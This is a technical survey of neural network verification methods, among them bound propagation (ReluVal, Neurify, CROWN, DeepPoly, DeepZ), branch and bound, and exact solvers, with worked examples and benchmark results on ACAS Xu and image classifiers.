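# How neural network verifiers borrow each other's techniques: symbolic propagation, splitting and exact solvers

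## What a neural network verifier must prove

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, or to find an input on which it does not. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so running the network on samples cannot prove that it behaves as required on all of them. Demand for verifiers comes largely from safety-critical control, such as aircraft collision avoidance, and from image classification, where a tiny change to a picture can change the label that a network assigns.

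Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks of ten or twenty hidden neurons. Several research groups then got much further, each by concentrating on one idea. Some carried ranges or linear formulas through the network layer by layer, some divided the problem into pieces, and some relied on an exact solver. The strongest tools now combine all three approaches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list α,β-CROWN as that year's winner. It propagates linear bounds, branches where they are too loose and, on smaller networks, also uses a mixed-integer solver.

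### Instances and answers

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and feeds the result to an activation function. Most of the verification literature concerns ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

A verification instance consists of a network f, an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs; competitions add a time limit. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the claim to prove as

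x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

For an image classifier, X might be the box of all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than ε, and Y might be the set of outputs in which the correct label scores highest. Any input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample that refutes the property.

Many verifiers look for a counterexample. They write down the constraints a counterexample would have to satisfy and try to show that no input meets them all, so results tables mark a proved property "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) turn the same question into an optimisation problem. They add layers to the end of the network so that it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. If the minimum of that output over X is positive, the property is true. If the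 minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. It is complete if it settles every instance, given enough time. A sound verifier can be incomplete because it computes a set larger than the true set of outputs. If the larger set fits inside Y, so does the true one. Otherwise, the true set may or may not fit, and the verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier that hits its time limit also leaves the property undecided.

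### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and one output:

a = x₁ + x₂
b = x₁ − x₂
y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The property to prove is y < 2.6. It is true, because y never exceeds 2.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to attempt the proof, replaces every number in the computation with a range. The sum of two numbers in [−1, 1] lies in [−2, 2], and so does their difference, so a and b both get the range [−2, 2]. ReLU cuts each range down to [0, 2], and adding the two gives y the range [0, 4]. The upper limit of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the property, which needs a limit below 2.6. The slack comes from the last addition, where interval arithmetic adds the maxima of a and b even though no single input produces both. Neuron a reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and b only when x₂ = −1. In a deep network, this kind of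 slack arises at every layer and compounds.

The ranges for a and b are intermediate bounds, meaning limits on the inputs of hidden neurons, and they have a second use. Had the range of a been entirely positive, its ReLU would have passed the value through unchanged; had it been entirely negative, the ReLU would have returned a constant zero. Either way the neuron would be linear over the whole region. Here both ranges straddle zero, so both neurons are unstable. Each can be active (input positive) or inactive (input negative), which makes four cases:

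| State of a | State of b | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | a + b = 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | a = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | b = x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

Within each case every formula is linear, and the four maxima together prove the property.

### Why the problem is hard

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many of these combinations of neuron states cannot occur for any input, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

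Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no trick will remove this difficulty in general, because the problem is NP-complete. That puts it in a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, but for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large instance. Their proof converts a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one entry true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and call the three entries of a clause q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expression

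1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is, so a single ReLU computes a clause. A last neuron adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query asks whether its value can reach n. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

The original proof had gaps, but its result stands. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs an extra component to hold each input near 0 or 1, but the published component also accepts 0.5. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in both halves of the argument and shows that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer. Besides this construction, the proof must show that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that running the network on the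 counterexample is not enough, because the proof must also guarantee a counterexample short enough to write down.

Verification is hard only because of the activation functions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if every neuron returned just its weighted sum, the problem would reduce to linear programming, which is easy by comparison.

Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered the smallest change to an input that alters the label, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to its components. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on that distance within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

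These statements concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues pointed out that solvers for other NP-complete problems often perform reasonably in practice, and the field relies on the hope that trained networks are easier to verify than networks constructed to encode 3-SAT problems.

### Linear programs and branching

Linear programming (LP) means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints. Solvers do this efficiently even with many variables. Each row of the table above is a linear program. In the first, the solver maximises 2x₁ while keeping the inputs within their limits and both a and b at least zero.

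Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) restricts some variables to whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent whether a ReLU is active, so a single MILP can describe the whole network exactly, including all four cases. Solving MILPs is itself NP-hard, but verifiers can use commercial solvers such as Gurobi, which are already heavily engineered for this kind of search.

Branch and bound avoids checking most of the cases. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem, bounds each piece, discards any piece whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. Suppose it splits the two-neuron problem on whether a is active. When a is inactive, ReLU(a) is zero and interval arithmetic alone gives y ≤ 2, which settles that half without splitting on b. Only the half where a is active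 needs more work. A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes, on which the ranges are narrower.

The scheme is broad enough that Bunel and colleagues could describe several published verifiers as instances of it, including Reluplex and Planet, which their developers had presented in quite different terms.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Many of the early tools were tested on the same set of networks, built for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original design looked up manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the speeds of the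 two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that when the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Their verifier, Reluplex, proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The proofs took a total of about 110 hours and more than 1.5 million case splits. Two other properties, which forbid a "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is directly ahead, held on all 42 networks tested. Reluplex found a counterexample to another property, about the advisory that should follow "weak left", confirming a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had also found.

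ACAS Xu favours tools that split the input region, because its networks have only five inputs (a small greyscale image of a digit has 784). By 2020, verifiers could quickly check the properties that had taken Reluplex hours. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) lists run times for the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. On one network, Reluplex took 4,888 seconds, and ReluVal, an early tool built on input splitting, took 1.04. The 2026 competition still used a version of the ACAS Xu benchmark, though success on it now shows little about how a verifier handles large networks.

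### Where the families started

Reluplex came from the tradition of satisfiability solvers, which search for an assignment that satisfies a set of logical constraints and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. The pair can temporarily violate the ReLU constraint while the algorithm repairs violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs to the same pair. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, tightened bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. In a test on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each query in 93 seconds or less. Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose solvers from the satisfiability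 tradition solved at most two each.

Reluplex is complete and returns counterexamples, but it struggled with large networks. Its implementation also used floating-point arithmetic, which, as its developers acknowledged, does not guarantee soundness. For one ACAS Xu network, the 2020 table of run times lists a violation found by Reluplex, while all five other entries list a proof.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, a verifier in which a satisfiability solver chooses neuron states and an LP solver checks whether a partial choice is still possible. Its main addition was a linear approximation of the entire network, which lets the LP solver rule out large groups of cases early. Planet also handled max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that Reluplex did not support. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet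 proved in under two minutes that pixel changes of up to 8% could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it timed out after four hours.

In that paper, Ehlers also tested the exact solver Gurobi on 500 collision-prediction instances. Gurobi alone was too slow to be practical, but after Ehlers added the linear approximation from Planet, a specialised verifier, to its input, it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

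Direct MILP encodings formed a separate family. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) is an early example and uses Gurobi as its solver. The approach is complete and needs no new search algorithm, but the solver used alone performed poorly in trials by Ehlers and by Katz and colleagues. In the trials by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi finished quickly when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

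The other two families gave up completeness for speed. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applies abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. It passes a shape containing all the inputs through each layer and keeps the result large enough to contain every true value. With boxes as the shapes, this is interval arithmetic. AI2 does better with zonotopes, centrally symmetric shapes that can record how quantities vary together. In the two-neuron network, the possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). A zonotope represents that diamond exactly, while interval arithmetic keeps the surrounding square, whose corner (2, 2) produces the false value of 4.

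AI2's results depended heavily on the choice of shape. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved 11 of 60 robustness properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. General polyhedra are tighter still, but they took days on even the smallest networks. In a comparison with Reluplex on a network of six layers of 200 neurons, with an hour per property, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties using sets of up to 64 zonotopes, while Reluplex proved 3. AI2 also handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. However, it could not disprove properties. Reluplex proved none on the nine-layer network, but it disproved some and returned counterexamples.

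Fast-Lin, from Weng and colleagues, bounds each output by linear formulas in the inputs, which it gets by replacing every unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below. It uses no solver, and most of its computation is a series of matrix multiplications comparable to running the network forward. The method computes a certified radius, a distance from a given image within which no input can change the label. On toy networks with two or three layers of 20 neurons, it was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but its radii were two to three times smaller than the exact ones (0.031 against 0.078 on the two-layer network). It handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core, while Reluplex could not handle networks of that size. Fast-Lin cannot prove that the label stays the same within any radius between its certified one and the exact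 one, even with more computing time.

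## Symbolic and linear bound propagation

In the two-neuron network, linear formulas can show that a and b depend on the same inputs, but plain ranges cannot. Fast-Lin is one of several verifiers from 2018 that carry linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. They all handle stable neurons exactly, but they differ in how they treat an unstable neuron, whose output no single linear formula can describe, and in how the resulting errors combine in later layers.

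### ReluVal's symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which stores a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, each written as a linear formula in the network's inputs. In the first layer the two formulas are identical, and for neuron a both are x₁ + x₂. To get a number from a formula, ReluVal sets each input to the end of its range that makes the formula largest (or smallest). It can choose each input's value separately because each input appears only once in the formula.

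At a linear layer, the signs of the weights decide which formula to use. Suppose a neuron computes 2p − 3q from two earlier neurons. It is largest when p is large and q is small, so its upper formula is twice the upper formula of p minus three times the lower formula of q. If W₊ holds the positive weights of a layer and W₋ the negative ones, the general rule is

upper′ = W₊ · upper + W₋ · lower
lower′ = W₊ · lower + W₋ · upper

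plus the layer's constants. ReluVal then collects terms, so that an input with opposite signs in two places partly or wholly cancels.

At a ReLU, ReluVal looks at the ranges of the two formulas:

- If the lower formula is never negative, the neuron is active and both formulas pass through unchanged.
- If the upper formula is never positive, the neuron is inactive and both formulas become 0.
- Otherwise the neuron is unstable. The lower formula becomes 0, and the upper formula becomes a constant, its own largest value. The upper formula survives only if it never goes negative itself, since ReLU would not change it.

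On the part of the input box where x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [0, 0.5], a ranges over [0.5, 1.5] and b over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2.5. Both neurons are active, so ReluVal keeps their formulas and adds them to get (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. This gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum on that sub-box.

Both neurons are unstable on the full box. ReluVal replaces each upper formula with the constant 2 and gets y ≤ 4, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. The formulas help only where neurons are stable, so ReluVal bisects the input region whenever its bound is too loose.

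### Neurify's sloping lines

The same group's next verifier, Neurify, replaces the constant with a sloping line. Let z be the input of an unstable neuron and let l < 0 < u be its intermediate bounds. The graph of ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then climbs at slope 1 to the point (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, the straight line joining its end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), never falls below it. That line climbs by u over a horizontal distance of u − l, so

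ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any other valid upper line must also pass on or above both end points, so none can be lower anywhere between them. For neuron a, with l = −2 and u = 2, the line is a/2 + 1. Neuron b gets b/2 + 1, and the sum is

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel even though both neurons are unstable. The upper bound on y drops from 4 to 3, but proving y < 2.6 still requires a split.

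*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented Neurify as a combination of two earlier tools, Planet and ReluVal. The upper line comes from Planet, in which Ehlers enclosed each unstable ReLU in a triangle that lies above zero and z and below the sloping line. Planet computed the bounds l and u with plain interval arithmetic, and wide bounds make the triangle large. Neurify used ReluVal's formulas to get narrower bounds. Fast-Lin uses the same lines, and Wang and colleagues described it as concurrent work.

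Neurify's lower line runs parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin: uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z). On the full box this gives y ≥ (a + b)/2 = x₁ ≥ −1, although y can never be negative. ReluVal's cruder rule gives y ≥ 0. Neurify's range for y is therefore [−1, 3] and ReluVal's is [0, 4], and neither contains the other. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the two rules in general. Wang and colleagues found, however, that on average Neurify's sloping lines removed about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's rule did.

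In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper formulas differ and have different ranges, so Neurify draws a separate line for each formula based on its range. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so applying it to an upper bound on the neuron's input gives an upper bound on its output. It is also tighter than using one pair of bounds for both formulas, because each line covers a shorter interval.

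### ReluVal and Neurify in tests

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on fifteen ACAS Xu properties, the ten from Katz and colleagues plus five new ones. They later added Neurify to the comparison. The table gives some of the run times from 2018, in seconds, and the totals for all fifteen properties.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 |
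| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| All fifteen | | over 1,513,000 | 177,844 | 19,301 |

Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the speedups on individual properties ranged from almost nothing on property 2 to more than 24,000 times on property 12, with a median of 107. Total time fell by a factor of at least 8.5, which is a lower bound because Reluplex timed out on some properties. Property 2 alone accounts for two-thirds of ReluVal's total time.

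Some of the speedup may also come from hardware. ReluVal checks its sub-boxes in parallel, which is hard to do in a solver like Reluplex. It ran without a GPU on a server with 8 cores according to the paper's abstract and 16 according to its description of the set-up. The paper does not report how many cores Reluplex used.

Neurify ran on an 8-core server. Wang and colleagues report that it was 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, but the fifteen ratios in their table have a mean of about 16 and a median of 10. The ReluVal and Reluplex times there match the earlier paper's to the hundredth of a second, so the group evidently copied them instead of rerunning the tools. Unlike ReluVal, Neurify also splits on neuron states and passes the resulting constraints to a linear solver, so we can't tell from these ratios how much the sloping lines contribute.

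Wang and colleagues tested the effect of symbolic intervals in an ablation that kept ReluVal's bisection but replaced plain intervals with symbolic ones. Average bisection depth fell by 49% and running time by 99.99%. Running time can fall much more than depth because each level of bisection can double the number of boxes. Going from 20 levels to 10, for example, can cut the number of boxes from about a million to about a thousand.

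For Neurify, the group built a hybrid that combined ReluVal's bisection with Neurify's sloping lines. They tested it on three networks that classify digits, using 100 random images and allowing ten minutes per case. The hybrid settled 15% more cases than ReluVal on average, and replacing its bisection with Neurify's neuron splits then settled up to 65% more. On these 784-input networks, the splitting method mattered more than the lines. ReluVal had already struggled with this many inputs. On a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, it proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by one grey level and 721 when it could change by two, and the share fell quickly towards zero for larger changes.

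Another test compared Neurify's propagation alone with the full tool on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. With changes of up to 5 grey levels, propagation alone settled 42 of 100 images, while the full tool settled 88, with 86 proofs and 2 counterexamples. With changes of up to 25 levels, propagation alone settled none, while the full tool settled 55, all by finding counterexamples. Better bounds and more splitting no longer produced proofs at that point, but they still guided the search for counterexamples.

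Neurify also analyzed a self-driving network with 10,276 ReLUs and 30,000 inputs, which was too large for Reluplex. It checked whether the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of the original. Within an hour per case, it proved this for 5 of 10 images when pixels could change by one level and for 1 of 10 when they could change by two. At eight levels, it found a counterexample for every image.

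### Choosing the lower line

Neurify and Fast-Lin use a lower line parallel to the upper one, but soundness does not require that. Any line αz with slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. On the two-neuron network, slope 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ a + b = 2x₁ ≥ −2, and slope 0 gives the exact bound y ≥ 0.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron to minimise the area between that line and the ReLU graph. Slope 0 leaves a triangle of area u²/2 to the right of the origin, and slope 1 leaves one of area l²/2 to the left. An intermediate slope leaves a weighted average of these two areas, so either slope 0 or slope 1 always gives the smallest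 area. CROWN uses slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise.

Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which both lines have slope u/(u − l), so comparing the two isolates the effect of the lower line. In a test on 100 images with a digit classifier that had four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's certified radius, measured by the largest change to any pixel, was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's (0.00997 against 0.00823). On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 26% larger. CROWN took about twice as long on one processor thread, at 3.6 seconds against 1.5 on the first network and 16.7 against 9.0 on the second. It also extends the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the two lines.

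*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which uses the same upper line and the same least-area rule. The group came from abstract interpretation, the tradition behind AI2, and described the method as a restricted form of polyhedron. A general polyhedron could keep both lower lines, z and 0, but DeepPoly keeps only one per neuron because the number of constraints could otherwise grow very rapidly from layer to layer.

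CROWN and DeepPoly use the same rule on ReLU networks except when u = |l|, where the two areas are equal. CROWN then takes slope 1 and DeepPoly takes slope 0. The two-neuron network is such a case, so CROWN's range for y is [−2, 3] and DeepPoly's is [0, 3]. The worked example in the DeepPoly paper starts with the same two neurons and also reaches limits of 0 and 3. The papers appeared within about two months of each other, and the DeepPoly paper's introduction compares the method with Fast-Lin and AI2 but not with CROWN. This suggests that the two groups reached the rule separately.

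### Forward and backward propagation

A tight relaxation of each neuron is not enough if later layers use it inconsistently. Suppose h = ReLU(a) on the full box, the next layer computes c = h + 4 and d = h + 2, and the output is c − d. Since c and d are always positive, their ReLUs change nothing and the output is always 2.

ReluVal and Neurify work forwards through the network and store only formulas in terms of the inputs. To bound c − d from above, they subtract the lower formula of d from the upper formula of c. As a result, h is treated as being at its upper limit in one formula and at its lower limit in the other. ReluVal's bound is 6 − 2 = 4, and Neurify's is (a/2 + 5) − (a/2 + 2) = 3.

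CROWN, DeepPoly and Fast-Lin work backwards from the output. They start with the output written in terms of the last hidden layer, c − d, and substitute one layer at a time, which gives (h + 4) − (h + 2). Here h cancels before the methods have to replace it with a line, so the answer is 2. If h had remained, an upper bound would have used only its upper line for a positive coefficient, or only its lower line for a negative one.

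Achieving this consistency takes time, because the two lines at each neuron depend on its intermediate bounds, and computing those bounds requires a backward pass from that neuron's layer. Zhang and colleagues give the total time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. Bounding the last layer alone takes about mn³ operations, and every earlier layer requires its own pass.

Zonotopes get the same cancellation in a single forward pass. DeepZ, the successor to AI2 that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, gives each unstable neuron an error variable of its own. For h this means

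h = a/2 + 1/2 + ε/2, with ε between −1 and 1.

As ε varies over its range, the formula covers the strip between the lines a/2 and a/2 + 1. Both c and d then contain the same ε, which cancels when DeepZ subtracts them. AI2 had used a slower and less precise general-purpose operation at each ReLU. Singh and colleagues instead looked for the two parallel lines that enclose the ReLU's graph with the least area between them, and found that their slope must be u/(u − l).

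DeepZ thus uses the same lines as Fast-Lin and Neurify, and in exact arithmetic it also gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. Suppose h enters the output with total weight w. For an upper bound, Fast-Lin adds w (the upper line's constant, 1, times w) if w is positive and 0 if w is negative. In DeepZ, the constant contributes w/2 and the error variable at most |w|/2, which also add up to w if w is positive and 0 if w is negative. Working forwards makes the formulas grow, because every unstable neuron adds a variable that all later layers must include. DeepZ nevertheless analysed a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons in 133 seconds per image on average.

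VeriNet, a 2020 verifier by Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio, uses error-based symbolic interval propagation. It keeps one formula per neuron and a separate record of the errors that earlier relaxations introduced. For ReLU networks, this is a zonotope in different notation. Like DeepZ, it needs the upper and lower bounding lines to be parallel, so it cannot use the lower slopes of 0 or 1 that helped CROWN.

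*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) presents a compromise, the tool DPNeurifyFV. It works forwards, using Neurify's separate relaxations and CROWN's choice of slopes. For selected unstable neurons, it stores the two formulas and passes on a fresh variable instead, as if the neuron were a new input. In the example, c and d become h + 4 and h + 2 again, and h cancels. The idea came from NeuroDiff, a 2020 tool that compares two networks and introduces fresh variables for the earliest unstable neurons.

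Fresh variables can also make bounds worse, because each one replaces an expression in the inputs and earlier variables, and the terms in that expression can no longer cancel. On one ACAS Xu network, adding variables by NeuroDiff's rule at first improved the output bound, then made it much worse. Kern and colleagues therefore allowed at most 20 fresh variables, limited the share in any one layer, and prioritized neurons with wide ranges.

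The table compares the methods on the two small examples. The last column gives the main cost.

| Method | Lower line | Range of y | Limit on c − d | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | constant 0 | [0, 4] | 4 | one forward pass |
| Neurify | parallel | [−1, 3] | 3 | one forward pass |
| Fast-Lin | parallel | [−1, 3] | 2 | a backward pass for each layer |
| DeepZ, VeriNet | parallel | [−1, 3] | 2 | one forward pass, with a new term per unstable neuron |
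| CROWN | slope 0 or 1 | [−2, 3] | 2 | a backward pass for each layer |
| DeepPoly | slope 0 or 1 | [0, 3] | 2 | a backward pass for each layer |
| DPNeurifyFV | slope 0 or 1 | [−2, 3] | 2 if h gets a fresh variable, otherwise 4 | one forward pass, with a new term per fresh variable |

No method in the table is best on every network. The backward methods and zonotopes treat shared neurons consistently, but they cannot use Neurify's separate lines for the lower and upper formulas.

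On ACAS Xu, consistency mattered a great deal. Kern and colleagues ran 180 instances on a single thread of a desktop computer, with a one-minute limit for each. DPNeurifyFV settled 178 of them in a total of 53 seconds. With fresh variables switched off and the same input splitting, it settled 169 in 1,391 seconds. That was slower than nnenum, the top tool on this benchmark in the 2021 competition, which settled 175 in 1,048 seconds on one process. Switching to NeuroDiff's rule for choosing the variables made much less difference, as the tool still settled 178 instances in 76 seconds.

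### Tuning the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly fix every slope by rule before they compute the output bound. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) treats the two as a single baseline and notes that they are fast but loose, and that more running time cannot improve them. The least-area rule is also a heuristic, since the smallest area at one neuron need not give the tightest bound on the output. Kern and colleagues noticed that after a split, the rule may switch a neuron's slope on the smaller box and loosen the bounds of later neurons.

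Sometimes the best slope for the lower line is neither 0 nor 1. Consider ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 1, whose minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line αz gives a bound equal to the minimum of (α − 1/2)z, which is −|α − 1/2|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.5, while slope 1/2 gives the exact minimum.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and searches for good values. The method, later called α-CROWN, computes a lower bound by backward propagation, finds how a small change in each slope would affect the bound, and adjusts all the slopes slightly to raise it. If a step takes a slope outside the interval from 0 to 1, the method resets it to the nearer end. This is projected gradient ascent, and it relies on the same automatic differentiation software used to train networks.

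On the two-neuron network with slopes s for a and t for b, the lower formula is

s(x₁ + x₂) + t(x₁ − x₂) = (s + t)x₁ + (s − t)x₂,

and its minimum over the box is −(s + t) − |s − t|. Start from CROWN's choice, s = t = 1, where the bound is −2. At a tie like this one, automatic differentiation software takes the derivative of |s − t| to be 0. That leaves a gradient of −1 for each slope, so the method reduces both equally. With a step size of 0.25, the slopes fall to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the bound rises to −1.5, −1, −0.5 and finally 0. Every set of slopes along the way gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point, for instance as soon as the bound proves the property.

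An LP solver that uses Planet's triangles keeps both lower lines, z and 0, for every neuron. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, with the same intermediate bounds, the best choice of slopes gives exactly the LP's answer, so adjusting the slopes alone cannot improve on it. Gradient steps may not reach the best slopes, so their bounds will probably be slightly worse than the LP's.

In practice, α-CROWN's bounds can be tighter than an LP solver's, because α-CROWN does not have to keep the intermediate bounds fixed. Those bounds also come from backward propagation and depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Improving them shrinks the triangles, which tightens the final bound. An LP solver needs l and u as fixed numbers, because treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted, the LP bound was much tighter at first, but the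 gradient method soon overtook it. A new LP built on the improved intermediate bounds was only slightly tighter than the gradient method. In its entry for *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the α,β-CROWN team gave this as its reason for not using an LP solver to tighten bounds.

Xu and colleagues also measured what the tuned slopes contributed to a complete verifier. Their baseline was BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that solves an LP for each piece. They kept its basic rule for choosing which neuron to split, replaced the LP with linear bound propagation, and used a GPU to process hundreds of pieces at once. They tested properties of CIFAR-10 classifiers with 3,000 to 6,000 ReLUs. The average times in seconds, with a one-hour limit, were as follows.

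| Version | Base network, easy | Base network, hard | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with an LP per piece | 522 | 2,875 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, many pieces at once | 587 | 3,014 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, one piece at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes, many pieces at once | 12 | 634 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, the GPU version was slower than the LP baseline because, although it processed pieces quickly, its bounds were too loose to discard them. Tuned slopes gave a speedup of 2 to 10 times even when pieces were processed one at a time, and parallel processing multiplied that speedup. The one-hour limit hides part of the difference, since BaBSR left 54% of the properties on the deep network unsettled, compared with 1.6% for the full method. The new method also beat BaBSR comfortably on a single processor core without a GPU, so faster hardware doesn't explain all of the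 speedup.

According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), α,β-CROWN still tries α-CROWN on the whole problem before it branches. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can now process tens of thousands of pieces of a problem on a GPU at once.

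## Splitting the input region

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds because hidden neurons have narrower ranges on each box. Fewer neurons are then unstable, and those that remain unstable have a smaller relaxation error. For a neuron with intermediate bounds l < 0 < u, the sloping upper line is furthest above ReLU at zero, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|), so halving both l and u halves the gap.

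The property to prove for the two-neuron network is y < 2.6. On the full box, both neurons range over [−2, 2], the gap at each is 1, and the bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove it. Splitting the box at x₁ = 0 narrows both ranges to [−2, 1] on the left half and [−1, 2] on the right half, and shrinks every gap to 2/3. On the left half, the two upper lines add up to (2x₁ + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3, so the property holds there. On the right half, they add up to (4x₁ + 4)/3, which reaches 8/3, still slightly too loose to prove the property.

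A second cut, of the right half at x₂ = 0, completes the proof. Where x₂ is positive, a is never negative, so its ReLU needs no relaxation. Neuron b ranges over [−1, 1], with a gap of 1/2. The bound is

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The other piece is the same with a and b exchanged, so its bound is also 2.5, and three boxes are enough to prove the property. ReluVal's constant upper bounds give 3 on each of the last two boxes, so ReluVal would have to keep splitting.

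Input splitting alone is not complete. For example, it cannot prove the property y ≤ 2, which is also true. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, y is 2 and b is 0, and b takes both signs in every box that contains this corner. If such a box has sides of length h, its upper bound on y is 2 + h/2, which approaches 2 as the box shrinks but never reaches it. Splitting on neuron states proves the same property with four cases. Kern and colleagues therefore do not describe DPNeurifyFV, which splits only inputs, as a complete verifier.

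### Choosing which input to cut

The number of boxes depends on which input the verifier cuts first. If it had cut x₂ first, both halves would have had a bound of 8/3 and needed another cut, so the proof would have required at least four boxes.

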